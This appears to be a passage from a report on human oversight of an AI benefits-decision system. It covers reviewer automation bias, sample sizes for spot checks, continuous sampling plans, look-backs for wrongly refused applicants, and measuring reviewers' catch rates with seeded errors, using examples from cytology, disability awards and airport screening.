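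Participants who judged first often had the right answer and then gave it up. So who resolves a disagreement between the reviewer and the system matters more than which of them answers first. If the official finds that the warehouse worker's regular income is below the limit and the system then proposes a refusal, the agency could keep the official's finding and pass the file to a colleague who has seen neither answer. Among the 1,000 doubtful cases, reviewers would disagree with the system about 81 times a month. At 20 minutes per fresh decision, the colleague would need about 27 hours a month.

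This proposal still needs testing. Even if judging first doesn't raise the catch rate, it leaves a useful record.

### Explanations help mainly people who learn the outcome

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. An agency that judged such a display by speed and user satisfaction would wrongly count it as a success.

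In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled experiments. Only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without that feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the data are also compatible with no gain.

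None of the papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain this. Feedback plausibly helps, though, because a reviewer who never finds out which refusals were wrong cannot learn that the reason "income above the limit" is unreliable for people with holiday pay.

Feedback is hard to arrange in a benefits office because appeals are slow and many applicants never file one. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. The agency should still send appeal outcomes to the official who approved the refusal. For faster feedback, it needs cases whose correct answer it already knows.

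### Training, warnings and practice on known errors

Experience helps reviewers catch some of the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 of these ratings. The British screening readers, who had 14 years' experience, also resisted false marks, but they still missed cancers when the software marked nothing.

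Warnings are easy to give, but their results are mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports some success with non-experts in a simulated medical task. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also followed the discriminatory model despite a warning. Reviewers can identify the wrong file from a specific warning, such as "The system counts one-off holiday pay as regular income", but not from a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

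Research on visual search gives some support to practice on known errors. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right. It also produced more false alarms, perhaps because people became more willing to report a target without getting better at telling targets from harmless objects.

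For the agency, that side effect could cancel the benefit. If bursts of practice raised the catch rate from 60% to 70% but also raised the rate of mistaken changes from 1% to 1.5%, reviewers would fix 140 errors and create 147. In the queue of 1,000 doubtful cases, the same change would raise the net gain from about 63 to 71, so the method suits such a queue better than a review of everything.

There is less evidence that inserting known errors into ordinary work, as catch trials do, improves detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Known errors are still useful for measuring how well reviewers detect mistakes.

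### Whether a weak checkpoint is worse than none

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues from the evidence on reviewers that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems, because people cannot reliably do what these policies require. A government can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have to defend, on the grounds that an official makes the final decision. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the supplier can both blame that official.

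Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets in public offices can reduce oversight to "procedural theater". He reports from his own research that people who grew used to direct answers from an AI system later became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Better working conditions would answer part of this criticism. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that overseers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had nearly all of these. They could replay each recording as often as they liked, and their classification was final. They had also learned how accurate the system was, but this knowledge was out of date by the second block. Reviewers need good conditions, but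 providing them does not show that reviewers catch any of the system's mistakes.

The best reply to Green accepts much of his evidence but rejects the idea that oversight must fail. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points to cases where oversight has worked, such as British child welfare staff who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and proposes making organisations test their human oversight. Green similarly wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

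They differ most over what should happen when reviewers fail the test, and the answer depends on what would replace the system. If officials would otherwise decide every claim by hand, a mediocre checkpoint may still be an improvement, because people with AI generally did better than people alone in the pooled experiments. Manual work also produces errors, as Centrelink found when it rechecked claims that its checkers had passed. But if the agency would not have automated refusals without promising that an official reads each one, Green's objection holds. Reviewers who catch 20% of the errors do not fulfil that promise, and the agency should stop automating those refusals until it has a check that works.

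## Setting up sampled review and spot checks

Where the benefits agency may release decisions without a person's approval, sampling is its main way to find out how good those decisions are. Before anyone opens a file, the agency should write down what counts as an error, how many files it will select and how, what the reviewers may see, and what it will do when they find errors. The ICO expects most of this in a written test plan, including the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance around it. If the agency makes these choices after seeing the results, it can too easily pick ones that make the results look acceptable.

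### Deciding what counts as an error

Laboratories that examine cervical smears for early signs of cancer have checked samples of their own work for decades, but their published error rates depend heavily on definitions. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the US public health agency, defines a laboratory's false-negative rate as the share of abnormal smears that its staff passed as normal. In an appendix, it gives published rates ranging from less than 1% to 93%. Some studies counted doubtful cells as misses while others counted only definite lesions, some divided by the wrong total, and some did not use random samples.

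The CDC gives an example of the problem with totals. A laboratory finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, and a second reading of the other 980 turns up five more. The laboratory missed five of 25 abnormal smears, or 20%, yet only 0.5% of its "normal" results were wrong.

The benefits agency has the same choice. Its system gets 2% of all decisions wrong, but if 150 of the errors are among the 3,000 refusals, as assumed earlier, 5% of refusals are wrong. The agency should report both figures, because the overall rate understates how likely a refusal is to be wrong.

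It also needs rules for awkward cases. A refusal that is correct for the wrong reason should have its own category, because the same reasoning will lead to a wrong refusal for another applicant. If an applicant forgot to upload a payslip, the refusal may be correct based on the documents on file even though the applicant qualifies. The system did not misread anything, but many such cases would suggest that the application form is confusing.

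### How many files to review

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all cases. A randomly chosen file is free of it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n files are all free of it is

(1 − p)^n.

If a fault affects 1% of cases, a sample of 299 files has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, because the probability that all 299 are unaffected is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

But the reviewer also has to notice the fault. If she catches it in a share c of the faulty files, each review finds it with probability p × c, and the chance of missing it in all n reviews is (1 − p × c)^n. With a catch rate of 60%, she needs 498 reviews for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of files. Dividing 3 by p × c gives a good estimate of this number.

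| Share of cases affected | Reviews for a 95% chance of including one | Reviews for a 95% chance of catching one (60% catch rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,663 |

Nobody knows p beforehand, so the agency has to choose the rarest fault it is unwilling to miss. Its illustrative sample of 500 a month is about right for a fault that affects one case in 100, but the misreading of holiday pay affects only 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. Reviewers have a 59% chance of catching at least one of these cases in a month and a 93% chance over three months, by which time about 90 people have received a wrong letter.

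A clean sample has a similar limit. If these reviewers find no errors in 498 files, the agency can be fairly confident that errors affect less than 1% of cases, but almost 100 of 10,000 cases could still contain errors.

### Finding a fault and measuring how common it is

One discovered error is enough to start an investigation, but estimating an error rate takes many more reviews. If perfect reviewers find 10 errors in 500 random files, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.7%. The agency would need about 3,000 reviews to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. A single month's sample therefore can't show that the rate has risen from 2% to 2.5%. Periodic review can detect such a rise by comparing samples from several months.

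Reviewers' own mistakes also distort the estimate. In 500 files, the agency's reviewers would flag about 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly object to about 5 correct decisions, or 1%. The resulting rate of 2.2% (11 flags) happens to be close to the true 2% because the missed errors and wrong objections nearly cancel out. If the supplier halved the system's error rate to 1%, the share of flagged files would fall only to 1.6%, so the improvement would look much smaller than it was.

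If the agency knows the catch rate c and the rate of mistaken objections f, it can correct for both:

estimated error rate = (share flagged − f) / (c − f).

Here the correction gives (0.022 − 0.01) / 0.59, or 2%. The agency can measure c with seeded errors and f with cases it knows to be correct. But the correction also increases the uncertainty, to about two percentage points either way for a sample of 500. Having a second person examine each flagged file helps more, because it keeps most of the mistaken objections out of the count.

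### Reviewing without seeing the system's answer

A reviewer who has to approve a decision must eventually see the system's answer, even if she judges the case first. In the heart-sound experiment, participants often gave up correct findings when they saw the system's answer. Sampled review after the fact avoids this because the decision doesn't need her approval. She can receive the warehouse worker's application without the refusal letter, decide the claim and never learn what the system decided. Software then compares the two answers.

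The agency has to remove all evidence of the outcome, including later payments and any appeal. The reviewer also should not know why the file was selected, because she is more likely to look for a reason to object if it is labelled "high risk".

At 20 minutes per blind decision, the sample of 500 takes 167 hours a month and costs $8,000, twice as much as before. An agency that can't afford this could use blind decisions only for the random part of its sample, since it uses that part to measure the error rate.

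Where the two answers differ, someone has to decide which is right. A Polish audit of smears offers a good model. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) examined smears that laboratories had reported as negative up to 42 months before the women were diagnosed with cervical cancer. Anyone who knew that history would be tempted to see cancer on every slide, so the researchers mixed two other slides in with each suspect one. Three experienced pathologists read the whole set independently, and a result was accepted if at least two agreed.

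The agency could do this on a smaller scale. Its reviewers would disagree with the system on about 11 files a month, and the agency could mix those with 22 on which they agreed. A second official would need about 11 hours to decide all 33 without seeing the system's answer or the first reviewer's.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In a *random* sample, every case has the same chance of selection. This method is the simplest and fairest, but it finds few errors in small groups. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 applicants hold several part-time jobs, and the system gets 20% of their cases wrong (again, illustrative numbers). These cases account for 60 of the 200 errors. A random sample of 500 would include about 15 of these applicants and 3 of the errors, of which reviewers would catch perhaps 2, too few to show that the group has a problem.

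In a *stratified* sample, the agency divides the cases into groups and draws a set number at random from each. If it reviews 100 cases from this group, they will include about 20 errors. The other 400 reviews, from the remaining 9,700 cases, will include about 6. The agency then has to weight the results by the size of each group, because the unweighted error rate would be 26 out of 500, or 5.2%. The weighted estimate is still 2%, and it is about as precise as the one from a simple random sample.

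*Risk-based* selection picks the cases that seem most likely to be wrong, based on low confidence scores, complaints or earlier findings. It finds more errors per review than random selection. In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), researchers re-read all the negative smears from clinics where more than 20% of results were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from other clinics. The false-negative fraction was 5.9%, compared with 3% when they re-read a random tenth of all negatives.

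The 5.9% applies only to the targeted smears, so it would be a poor estimate of the laboratory's overall performance. According to the CDC, a focused review helps locate problems, but only a random review can measure a false-negative rate or compare laboratories.

A stronger reason to keep part of the sample random is that people choose risky cases based on what they already suspect. If the agency reviews only low-confidence cases, it misses the mistakes the system makes with high confidence. The agency then records no errors among high-confidence cases, concludes that they are safe and moves even more reviews away from them. Random selection is the only method here that does not depend on someone correctly guessing where the errors are.

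The agency might split its 500 reviews evenly between random and targeted cases. The 250 random reviews have a 78% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of cases in one month and a 95% chance over two. Software should draw the random cases, and reviewers should not be able to swap a long file for a shorter one, because difficult files probably contain more errors.

Spot checks come on top of the sample. A supervisor might open 20 refusals the morning after a software update, or after a charity calls about three similar complaints. This is quick and sometimes finds a fault weeks before the sample would. The agency should log spot checks separately, because files picked on a hunch can't be used to estimate an error rate. Spot checks also don't give the unchecked decisions the human involvement that the law may require.

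### A rule for moving between full and sampled review

A fixed sample stays the same size whether the system is working well or badly. Manufacturers solved a similar problem with CSP-1, a plan for goods on a production line that the quality engineer H. F. Dodge published in 1943. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes the procedure. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row, called the clearing number, have no defects. They then check only a fraction of the items until they find a defect, and then go back to checking every item.

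Call the clearing number i, the sampling fraction s and the error rate p. A period of full review lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) cases on average. A period of sampling lasts 1 / (s × p) cases, because reviewers find an error in that share of the cases that pass. Combining the two gives the share of all cases that reviewers read:

F = s / (s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)^i).

If reviewers notice every error they see and the agency corrects it, the share of cases still wrong is p × (1 − F), where p is the error rate before review (2% for the agency) and F is the share of cases reviewed. With a sampling fraction of 10%, requiring 50 clean cases in a row before sampling starts leaves about 1.5% of cases wrong, and requiring 200 leaves about 0.3%. The stricter rule costs more because runs of 200 clean cases are rare when one case in 50 is wrong. Reviewers would read 86% of all cases, at about $69,000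 a month, compared with 23% and $19,000 under the 50-case rule.

If reviewers catch every error in the decisions they check, the plan also limits the damage when the system gets worse, because they find errors more often and so spend more time on full review. With i = 50 and s = 10%, the average share of decisions still wrong after review never exceeds about 2.2%, whatever the system's error rate. The standards body ASTM (2021) calls this maximum the average outgoing quality limit.

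Imperfect reviewers miss some errors in the files they read, and because each missed error is counted as a clean case, the agency also returns to sampling too early. Using p × c in place of p in the formula for F allows for this. The share of errors left is then p × (1 − c × F).

| Clean cases required in a row | Catch rate | Share of cases reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 23% | 1.5% |
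| 50 | 60% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 86% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 60% | 55% | 1.3% |

The limit on remaining errors also no longer holds when reviewers miss errors. If the system's error rate jumped to 10%, perfect reviewers working with i = 50 would leave errors in 0.4% of decisions, while reviewers who catch 60% of errors would leave them in 5.7%. Mistaken objections return the agency to full review unnecessarily, so only errors that a second person has confirmed should count.

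The formulas describe long-run averages. In simulations of CSP-1, Mayureesawan found them very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000 items. The agency's 10,000 monthly cases easily exceed that minimum, but a type of decision that comes up 50 times a month falls far short of it.

The agency would also need staff who can switch to full review at short notice, and the plan would prevent harm only if the agency held each case until its review was finished. An AI system is more likely than a machine tool to repeat one fault in every similar case. When reviewers find such a fault, it is often better to hold all the cases of that kind than to follow the plan and review everything until the next 50 happen to be clean.

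### Cervical smears: what re-reading a tenth achieved

American laboratories must re-read at least 10% of the cervical smears that their staff have judged negative, under federal rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*. The sample must include both random cases and cases from higher-risk patients, and the laboratory must finish the second reading before it reports those results. The rules also cap the first reading at 100 slides per person in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which at the maximum pace averages just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories may not treat this cap as a performance target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each reader, based partly on the re-read slides, and reassesses it at least every six months.

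These rules are careful, but the 10% re-reading seems to find very little. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) uses data from a clinical trial with 25,124 slides. People who re-read slides missed 73% of the abnormal slides left after the first reading, more than three times the first reading's miss rate. Re-reading lowered the laboratory's false-negative rate by less than one percent. It found only 11 abnormal cases, so the 73% is imprecise, but it fits research on how easily people miss rare targets. The paper also concludes that re-reading cannot be used to calculate the first readers' error rate, because nobody knows how many errors the second reader missed. This is a serious objection to the CDC's formula, and the agency can answer it only by measuring what share of errors its own reviewers catch.

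Several European laboratories instead gave every negative slide a quick second look. Baker, Melcher and Smith (1995), in *Role of re-screening of cervical smears in internal quality control*, reported on 117,890 negative smears and found far more missed cases this way than by re-reading a random 10%. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis*, pooled 14 studies and found that a rapid look at all negatives would find 4.7 times as many additional abnormal smears as a full re-reading of 10% of them, and 7.9 times as many high-grade abnormalities. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, Wales settled on a 60-second look at every slide judged negative or inadequate. At least two Welsh laboratories had tested the method by mixing in slides they knew to be positive.

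The benefits agency could skim all 10,000 files instead of reading a few carefully. At one minute each, this would take 167 hours, the same as 1,000 careful reviews. Careful reviewers would catch 12 of the roughly 20 errors in a random 1,000 files, so skimming would find more if it caught just over 6% of all errors, which seems achievable. But if the scores work as assumed earlier, careful review of the 1,000 least confident cases would catch 72 errors, and skimming would have to catch 36% of all errors to match that. That may be harder with benefits files than with cell samples, because a trained reader may see an abnormal cell at a glance, while an official has to read the lines of a payslip to find the holiday pay.

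Quick looks also raise many false alarms. In the pooled studies, only about 9% of the slides that readers marked as suspicious were abnormal. If skimming wrongly flagged correct decisions at the 2.8% rate implied by those studies, the agency would have to review 274 extra files properly, which would take another 46 hours.

There is less evidence about the effect of the workload cap. In a 2012 comment, *Automated Cytology Workload*, the independent consultant Gill argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough. *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, sets the limit at 80 slides for staff who read only cervical smears. Limits rose when machines began to help with the reading. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, US regulators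 allowed 200 slides a day with one such device and 170 with another. A benefits agency may face the same pressure to raise its reviewers' caseloads when a supplier adds highlights or summaries to the screen. It should measure the catch rate with the new tool before raising them.

### Disability awards: half the favourable decisions

In the United States, state offices decide who counts as disabled for federal benefits, and the Social Security Administration must review at least half of their favourable decisions before payment starts. PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, a summary of the statute, adds that these reviews should focus on the decisions most likely to be wrong. People make these decisions, but this process is one of the largest examples of sampled review before a benefit decision takes effect.

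According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, reviewers examined 354,496 new awards in the 2024 fiscal year, or 51.3% of the total. They sent 4.1% back to the state offices for correction, and the administration expected 1.6% to change from an award to a denial. The error rate again depends heavily on what counts as an error. Neither figure is the error rate for all awards, because the reviews focus on doubtful ones.

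The programme cost about $74 million, including appeals, and should save the federal government an estimated $919 million over the applicants' lifetimes, or roughly $12 for every dollar spent.

That calculation has a large gap because reviewers check only favourable decisions. They can withdraw an award made in error, but they never find people a state office wrongly refused. If the benefits agency copied this design, its reviewers would look for the 50 errors among its 7,000 grants and miss the 150 among its refusals, including the warehouse worker's.

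Of the 5,707 awards expected to become denials, the Social Security Administration estimates that only about 3,100 will still be denials after all appeals. Some 45% of the people who lose an award in review will therefore eventually win it back. Applicants may bring new evidence to an appeal, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. Still, an agency that counts every award reversed in review as an error caught will overstate what its reviewers achieve.

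The administration says that feedback may also lead state officials to work more carefully, a benefit it does not count in the savings. Sampling alone does not make an AI system more careful, so the agency gets a comparable benefit only if somebody uses the findings to fix the system.

### Fixing in advance what a finding triggers

Managers tend to argue about a threshold once a bad result has crossed it, so the agency should agree on the consequences of a finding beforehand. They might look like this (thresholds illustrative):

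| Finding | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| One confirmed error | Corrects the case, informs the applicant and looks for the cause |
| An error whose cause could recur | Searches past cases and alerts whoever can halt that part of the system |
| 12 or more confirmed errors in a random 500 | Draws a second sample at once and holds new refusals for approval until it has the results |
| Sample not finished on time | Reports the month as unchecked, not as free of errors |

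The threshold of 12 is calculated to cause few false alarms. If the system's error rate stays at 2% and reviewers catch 60% of errors, they find 6 a month on average, and chance alone produces 12 or more only about once in 50 months. However, if the error rate doubled to 4%, reviewers would reach 12 in only about half of the months. A lower threshold or a larger sample would give earlier warning but also more false alarms.

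The response to errors found in a sample should depend on their kind as well as their number. Ten unrelated slips may mean the system is working as expected, while two misread holiday payments in one sample suggest dozens more among the unreviewed cases.

### Looking back for similar cases

By the time a reviewer finds the warehouse worker's holiday payment, other people with the same kind of payslip have already received refusals, and most will never know why. Finding and correcting their cases is called a look-back.

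The agency first has to decide how far back to look. US laboratories test their equipment with control samples with known results each day they examine patients' specimens. When a control fails, the rules in the eCFR require the laboratory to re-evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. The agency could similarly run a fixed set of invented applications, including one with holiday pay, through its system every day. If the system handled that case correctly until 3 March, the look-back starts there. Without such tests, the agency may have to go back to the system's launch. A clean monthly sample is poor evidence that the fault was absent, because reviewers of 500 files miss a fault of this size 41% of the time.

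The agency must then decide which files to review. Suppose the fault has existed for three months, and the agency issued 9,000 refusals in that time, about 90 of them wrong because of it. Reviewing all 9,000 would take 1,500 hours and cost $72,000. If a text search of the payslips for "holiday", "leave" and similar words narrows these to 600, reviewing them would take 100 hours and cost $4,800. Officials should know which fault they are looking for in this review, since the blind method is for measuring error rates and judging whether an earlier reviewer should have noticed something.

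Re-reading all of a laboratory's past cervical smears is rarely productive, according to the CDC. As evidence, it cites a Rhode Island hospital that had almost 30,000 smears re-read after inspectors found serious deficiencies there in 1993. The hospital's laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases. The CDC's working group preferred to invite the women for a new test, which also shows their current health.

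A benefits agency, unlike a laboratory, usually has more reason to recheck old files than to invite people to apply again. A new application would show whether people qualify now, but it would not pay them for the months they missed, and the CDC accepts that some people never respond to such invitations. The old file usually contains everything the agency needs to work out what it owed. A yield of 0.6%, or about 180 people in 30,000, is disappointing for a laboratory, but for a benefits agency it means many families went without rent money.

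The agency should correct these cases without waiting for anyone to apply or appeal. It should pay the arrears, explain the mistake and ask whether the refusal caused other losses, such as late fees. If an old mistake affects a patient's current care, US laboratories have to notify the patient's doctor and issue an amended report. The agency has reason to go further and tell everyone affected, because each of them lost money even if they no longer need the support.

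The agency should also test the search by reviewing a random sample of the 8,400 refusals that it did not pick out. The search may have missed payslips that call the payment "PTO" or use another language. Even if officials reviewed 299 sampled refusals, missed nothing and found none affected, this would only show that fewer than 1% of the 8,400 are affected, which could still mean more than 80 people. The agency should therefore publish a short description of the fault, so that anyone the search missed can recognise their case and ask for it to be reopened.

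## Periodic review of the system and its reviewers

The agency could check past cases for misread holiday pay only because a reviewer had noticed the payment on one payslip. If nobody had noticed it, a periodic review of the agency's totals could still have found the fault. Periodic review also tests whether the reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

### What only the totals show

In the illustrative agency, the system refuses about 3,000 of 10,000 applications a month. Chance alone moves that number by up to about 90 either way in most months. The holiday-pay fault adds 30 wrong refusals, too few for an analyst to notice in the total.

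Suppose that 600 of the applicants have recently had their hours changed, that the system normally refuses 180 of them, and that all 30 people affected by the fault are in this group. Refusals in the group rise to 210. Chance moves the group's total by only about 22 either way, so the rise of 30 stands out in the first month.

An analyst who compares 20 groups in this way should expect about one to stand out each month by chance. A real rise can also have an innocent cause, such as seasonal layoffs that bring in more people who don't qualify. When a group stands out, the agency should read files from that group before drawing any conclusion.

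To compare groups, the agency also needs to know who belongs to them. According to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, most of the recruitment tools the ICO looked at ended by asking candidates an optional question about their demographics. Employers used the answers to monitor for bias and not to make hiring decisions. A benefits agency could do the same, although people who skip the question may differ from those who answer it.

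A system can also become less accurate over time, for example because employers change the layout of their payslips. Engineers call this drift. Samples reveal drift slowly. With 500 random files a month and a 60% catch rate, reviewers find about 18 errors a quarter if the error rate is 2%, and about 27 if it has risen to 3%. If the rate is still 2%, chance produces a count of 27 or more in only about 3% of quarters, so 27 is a reasonable alarm level. But after a rise to 3%, the count reaches 27 only about half the time, so the agency may need two or three quarters to notice.

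Officials can handle each appeal well and still miss the fault behind them. Suppose that each month, three of the 30 people wrongly refused over holiday pay decide to appeal, and three different officials read the payslips and grant the claims. After six months the agency has corrected 18 cases, another 162 people have gone without support, and the fault is still there. The agency can see the pattern only if appeal officials record why they reversed each decision and somebody counts the reasons.

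### What to assemble, and how often

Before each review, an analyst should put together:

- outcomes for each type of decision and each group of applicants
- confirmed errors from the random sample, kept separate from those found in targeted checks
- overrides, with a second reader's view of whether they were right
- results of seeded errors
- appeals and complaints, counted by reason
- review times and the length of the queue
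- every change to the model, its instructions, the benefit rules or the review team since the last review
- a list of the data that is missing

If a fault makes the system wrongly refuse 30 people a month, it can affect 90 people before a quarterly review and 360 before an annual one. But one month's sample is often too small to show a change. A sensible default is to produce the figures every month and hold a full review every quarter.

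In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects employers to test regularly for biased outputs. It lists monthly bias reviews as good practice to consider but does not require them. Some employers told the ICO that they already carry out such reviews, but its *Recruitment rewired* says the findings did not come from an audit, so it is uncertain how thorough those reviews are.

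Some events should bring the next review forward. The most obvious is a new version of the model, because earlier error and catch rates may no longer apply. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, recommends measuring again after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task). For the benefits agency, other triggers would include new benefit rules, a sudden rise in reviewers' caseloads, several successful appeals for the same reason and a month in which nobody finished reviewing the sample.

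### Who attends, and what they can decide

The people at the review need to be able to explain the figures and act on them. Gaube and colleagues assign developers to watch the system's overall behaviour and retrain or redesign it, and compliance officers to enforce legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a compliance officer can use patient reports to require that the model be retrained.

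The agency also needs an official who handles appeals and at least one reviewer who reads files every day at the meeting. The reviewer may know that a supervisor discourages overrides, which no log would show. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and senior management to receive the test results. The manager responsible for clearing the queue should not chair the meeting, because most of the possible decisions make the queue longer.

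The meeting should end in one of four decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Error and catch rates are within agreed limits, and no important data is missing | No change until the next review |
| Tighten review | Errors have risen in one type of decision, and reviewers are good at catching them | Hold every refusal involving irregular income for approval |
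| Restrict use | The system fails for an identifiable group or kind of case | Officials decide those claims by hand |
| Halt | The agency can't confine the fault, or manual handling would do less harm | All new claims go to manual handling |

Tightening review achieves little if the reviewers miss most errors. If they catch only 10% of errors, holding another 1,000 ordinary cases for them to review costs $8,000 and catches two errors. Restricting the system's use would protect more people until the agency has fixed its review process. Managers may still be tempted to tighten review, whatever the problem, because it keeps the system running.

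Missing data should never count as a good result. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires airports to report monthly how well their X-ray screeners do on test images. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports reported nothing in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had switched the test images off because the software did not work with their new X-ray machines. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

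Managers at the ten airports the auditors contacted used the results to decide who needed training. But TSA headquarters had never systematically analysed the results for national trends. It could not tell whether screeners across the country were missing the same kind of object, although it was collecting much of the data it needed.

### Comparing overrides with known errors

In one of the ICO's case studies, an employer used a chat-based tool that rated job applicants green, amber or red. In principle, an applicant rated red could still get an interview. But the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to applicants rated red, and the regulator saw no evidence of periodic checks for accuracy, fairness or bias. Without that count, the employer could not show that its reviewers ever disagreed with the tool.

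A simple count of overrides can expose very weak reviewing. Suppose the agency's reviewers check all 10,000 proposed decisions in a month and override 20, while audits find that the system got 200 wrong. Even if every override was correct, the reviewers caught at most 20 of the 200 errors, or 10%. In general,

catch rate ≤ number of overrides / number of errors in the system's proposals.

The auditors have to examine what the system proposed, before reviewers changed anything. If they instead find 200 errors in the final decisions, after reviewers corrected up to 20, the system made up to 220 errors and reviewers caught at most about 9% of them.

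The number of errors is usually an estimate. If it comes from a random sample of 500 files, the plausible range is about 100 to 370 errors. The limit would then be between 20% (for 100 errors) and 5% (for 370), far below the 60% the agency was counting on.

This calculation can show that reviewers are doing badly, but not that they are doing well. In the example, reviewers who perform as assumed override 218 decisions, 120 of them rightly, and the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. Someone who overrode 200 cases at random would make nearly as many overrides but catch only about four errors.

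Ghanem argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is nearly always right for a reviewer with a normal caseload of about 720 files a month. If she caught 60% of the errors, the chance that she would correct none in a month is about one in 6,000. If she has seen only 50 files, that chance is 55%, so the agency should check how many files a reviewer has seen before accusing her of not reviewing.

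The ICO expects organisations to have a process for reviewing again any decisions that a reviewer approved without reading the files, and for overturning them where necessary.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

To measure the catch rate directly, the agency needs errors it already knows about. A second official would have to recheck about 2,500 files to find 50 real ones. At 20 minutes for each blind decision, that would take about 833 hours. Reviewers can work through 50 seeded errors in about eight hours, although someone has to create them first.

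Suppose reviewers catch 31 of 50 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 62%, but with so few cases it could be some way off. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate this uncertainty, is

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²),

where k is the number caught, n is the number seeded and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result here is about 48% to 74%. If the agency needs a catch rate of at least 60%, this test neither confirms nor rules it out.

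Comparing results takes even more cases. Two monthly catch rates based on 50 errors each have to differ by about 19 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Results for individual reviewers are even less reliable, because 50 errors shared among 14 reviewers is three or four each. Over a year, 600 seeded errors would be enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about four percentage points.

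Some of the invented cases should be ones that the system decided correctly. Including them makes it possible to measure how often reviewers mistakenly override the system. It also stops reviewers from rejecting a case unread because they recognise it as invented, which they could do if every invented case contained an error.

An official working through the queue of 1,000 doubtful cases, where 12% of decisions are wrong, would come across 50 real errors in about 420 files. That takes 140 hours, which may be feasible once or twice a year, and using real errors avoids the problems of invented cases.

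### What airports have learned from projected threats

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message showing whether she detected the added item (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). In the United States, managers must monitor the results every month and provide extra training for screeners who score below a target.

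The results can reveal problems with working conditions as well as with individuals. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, summarises a study of working screeners. When the workload was high, detection fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. A benefits agency that pooled enough months of results could compare catch rates early and late in the day.

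But screeners can often tell that a projected threat is artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through another item or because no terrorist would leave a gun on top of a purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

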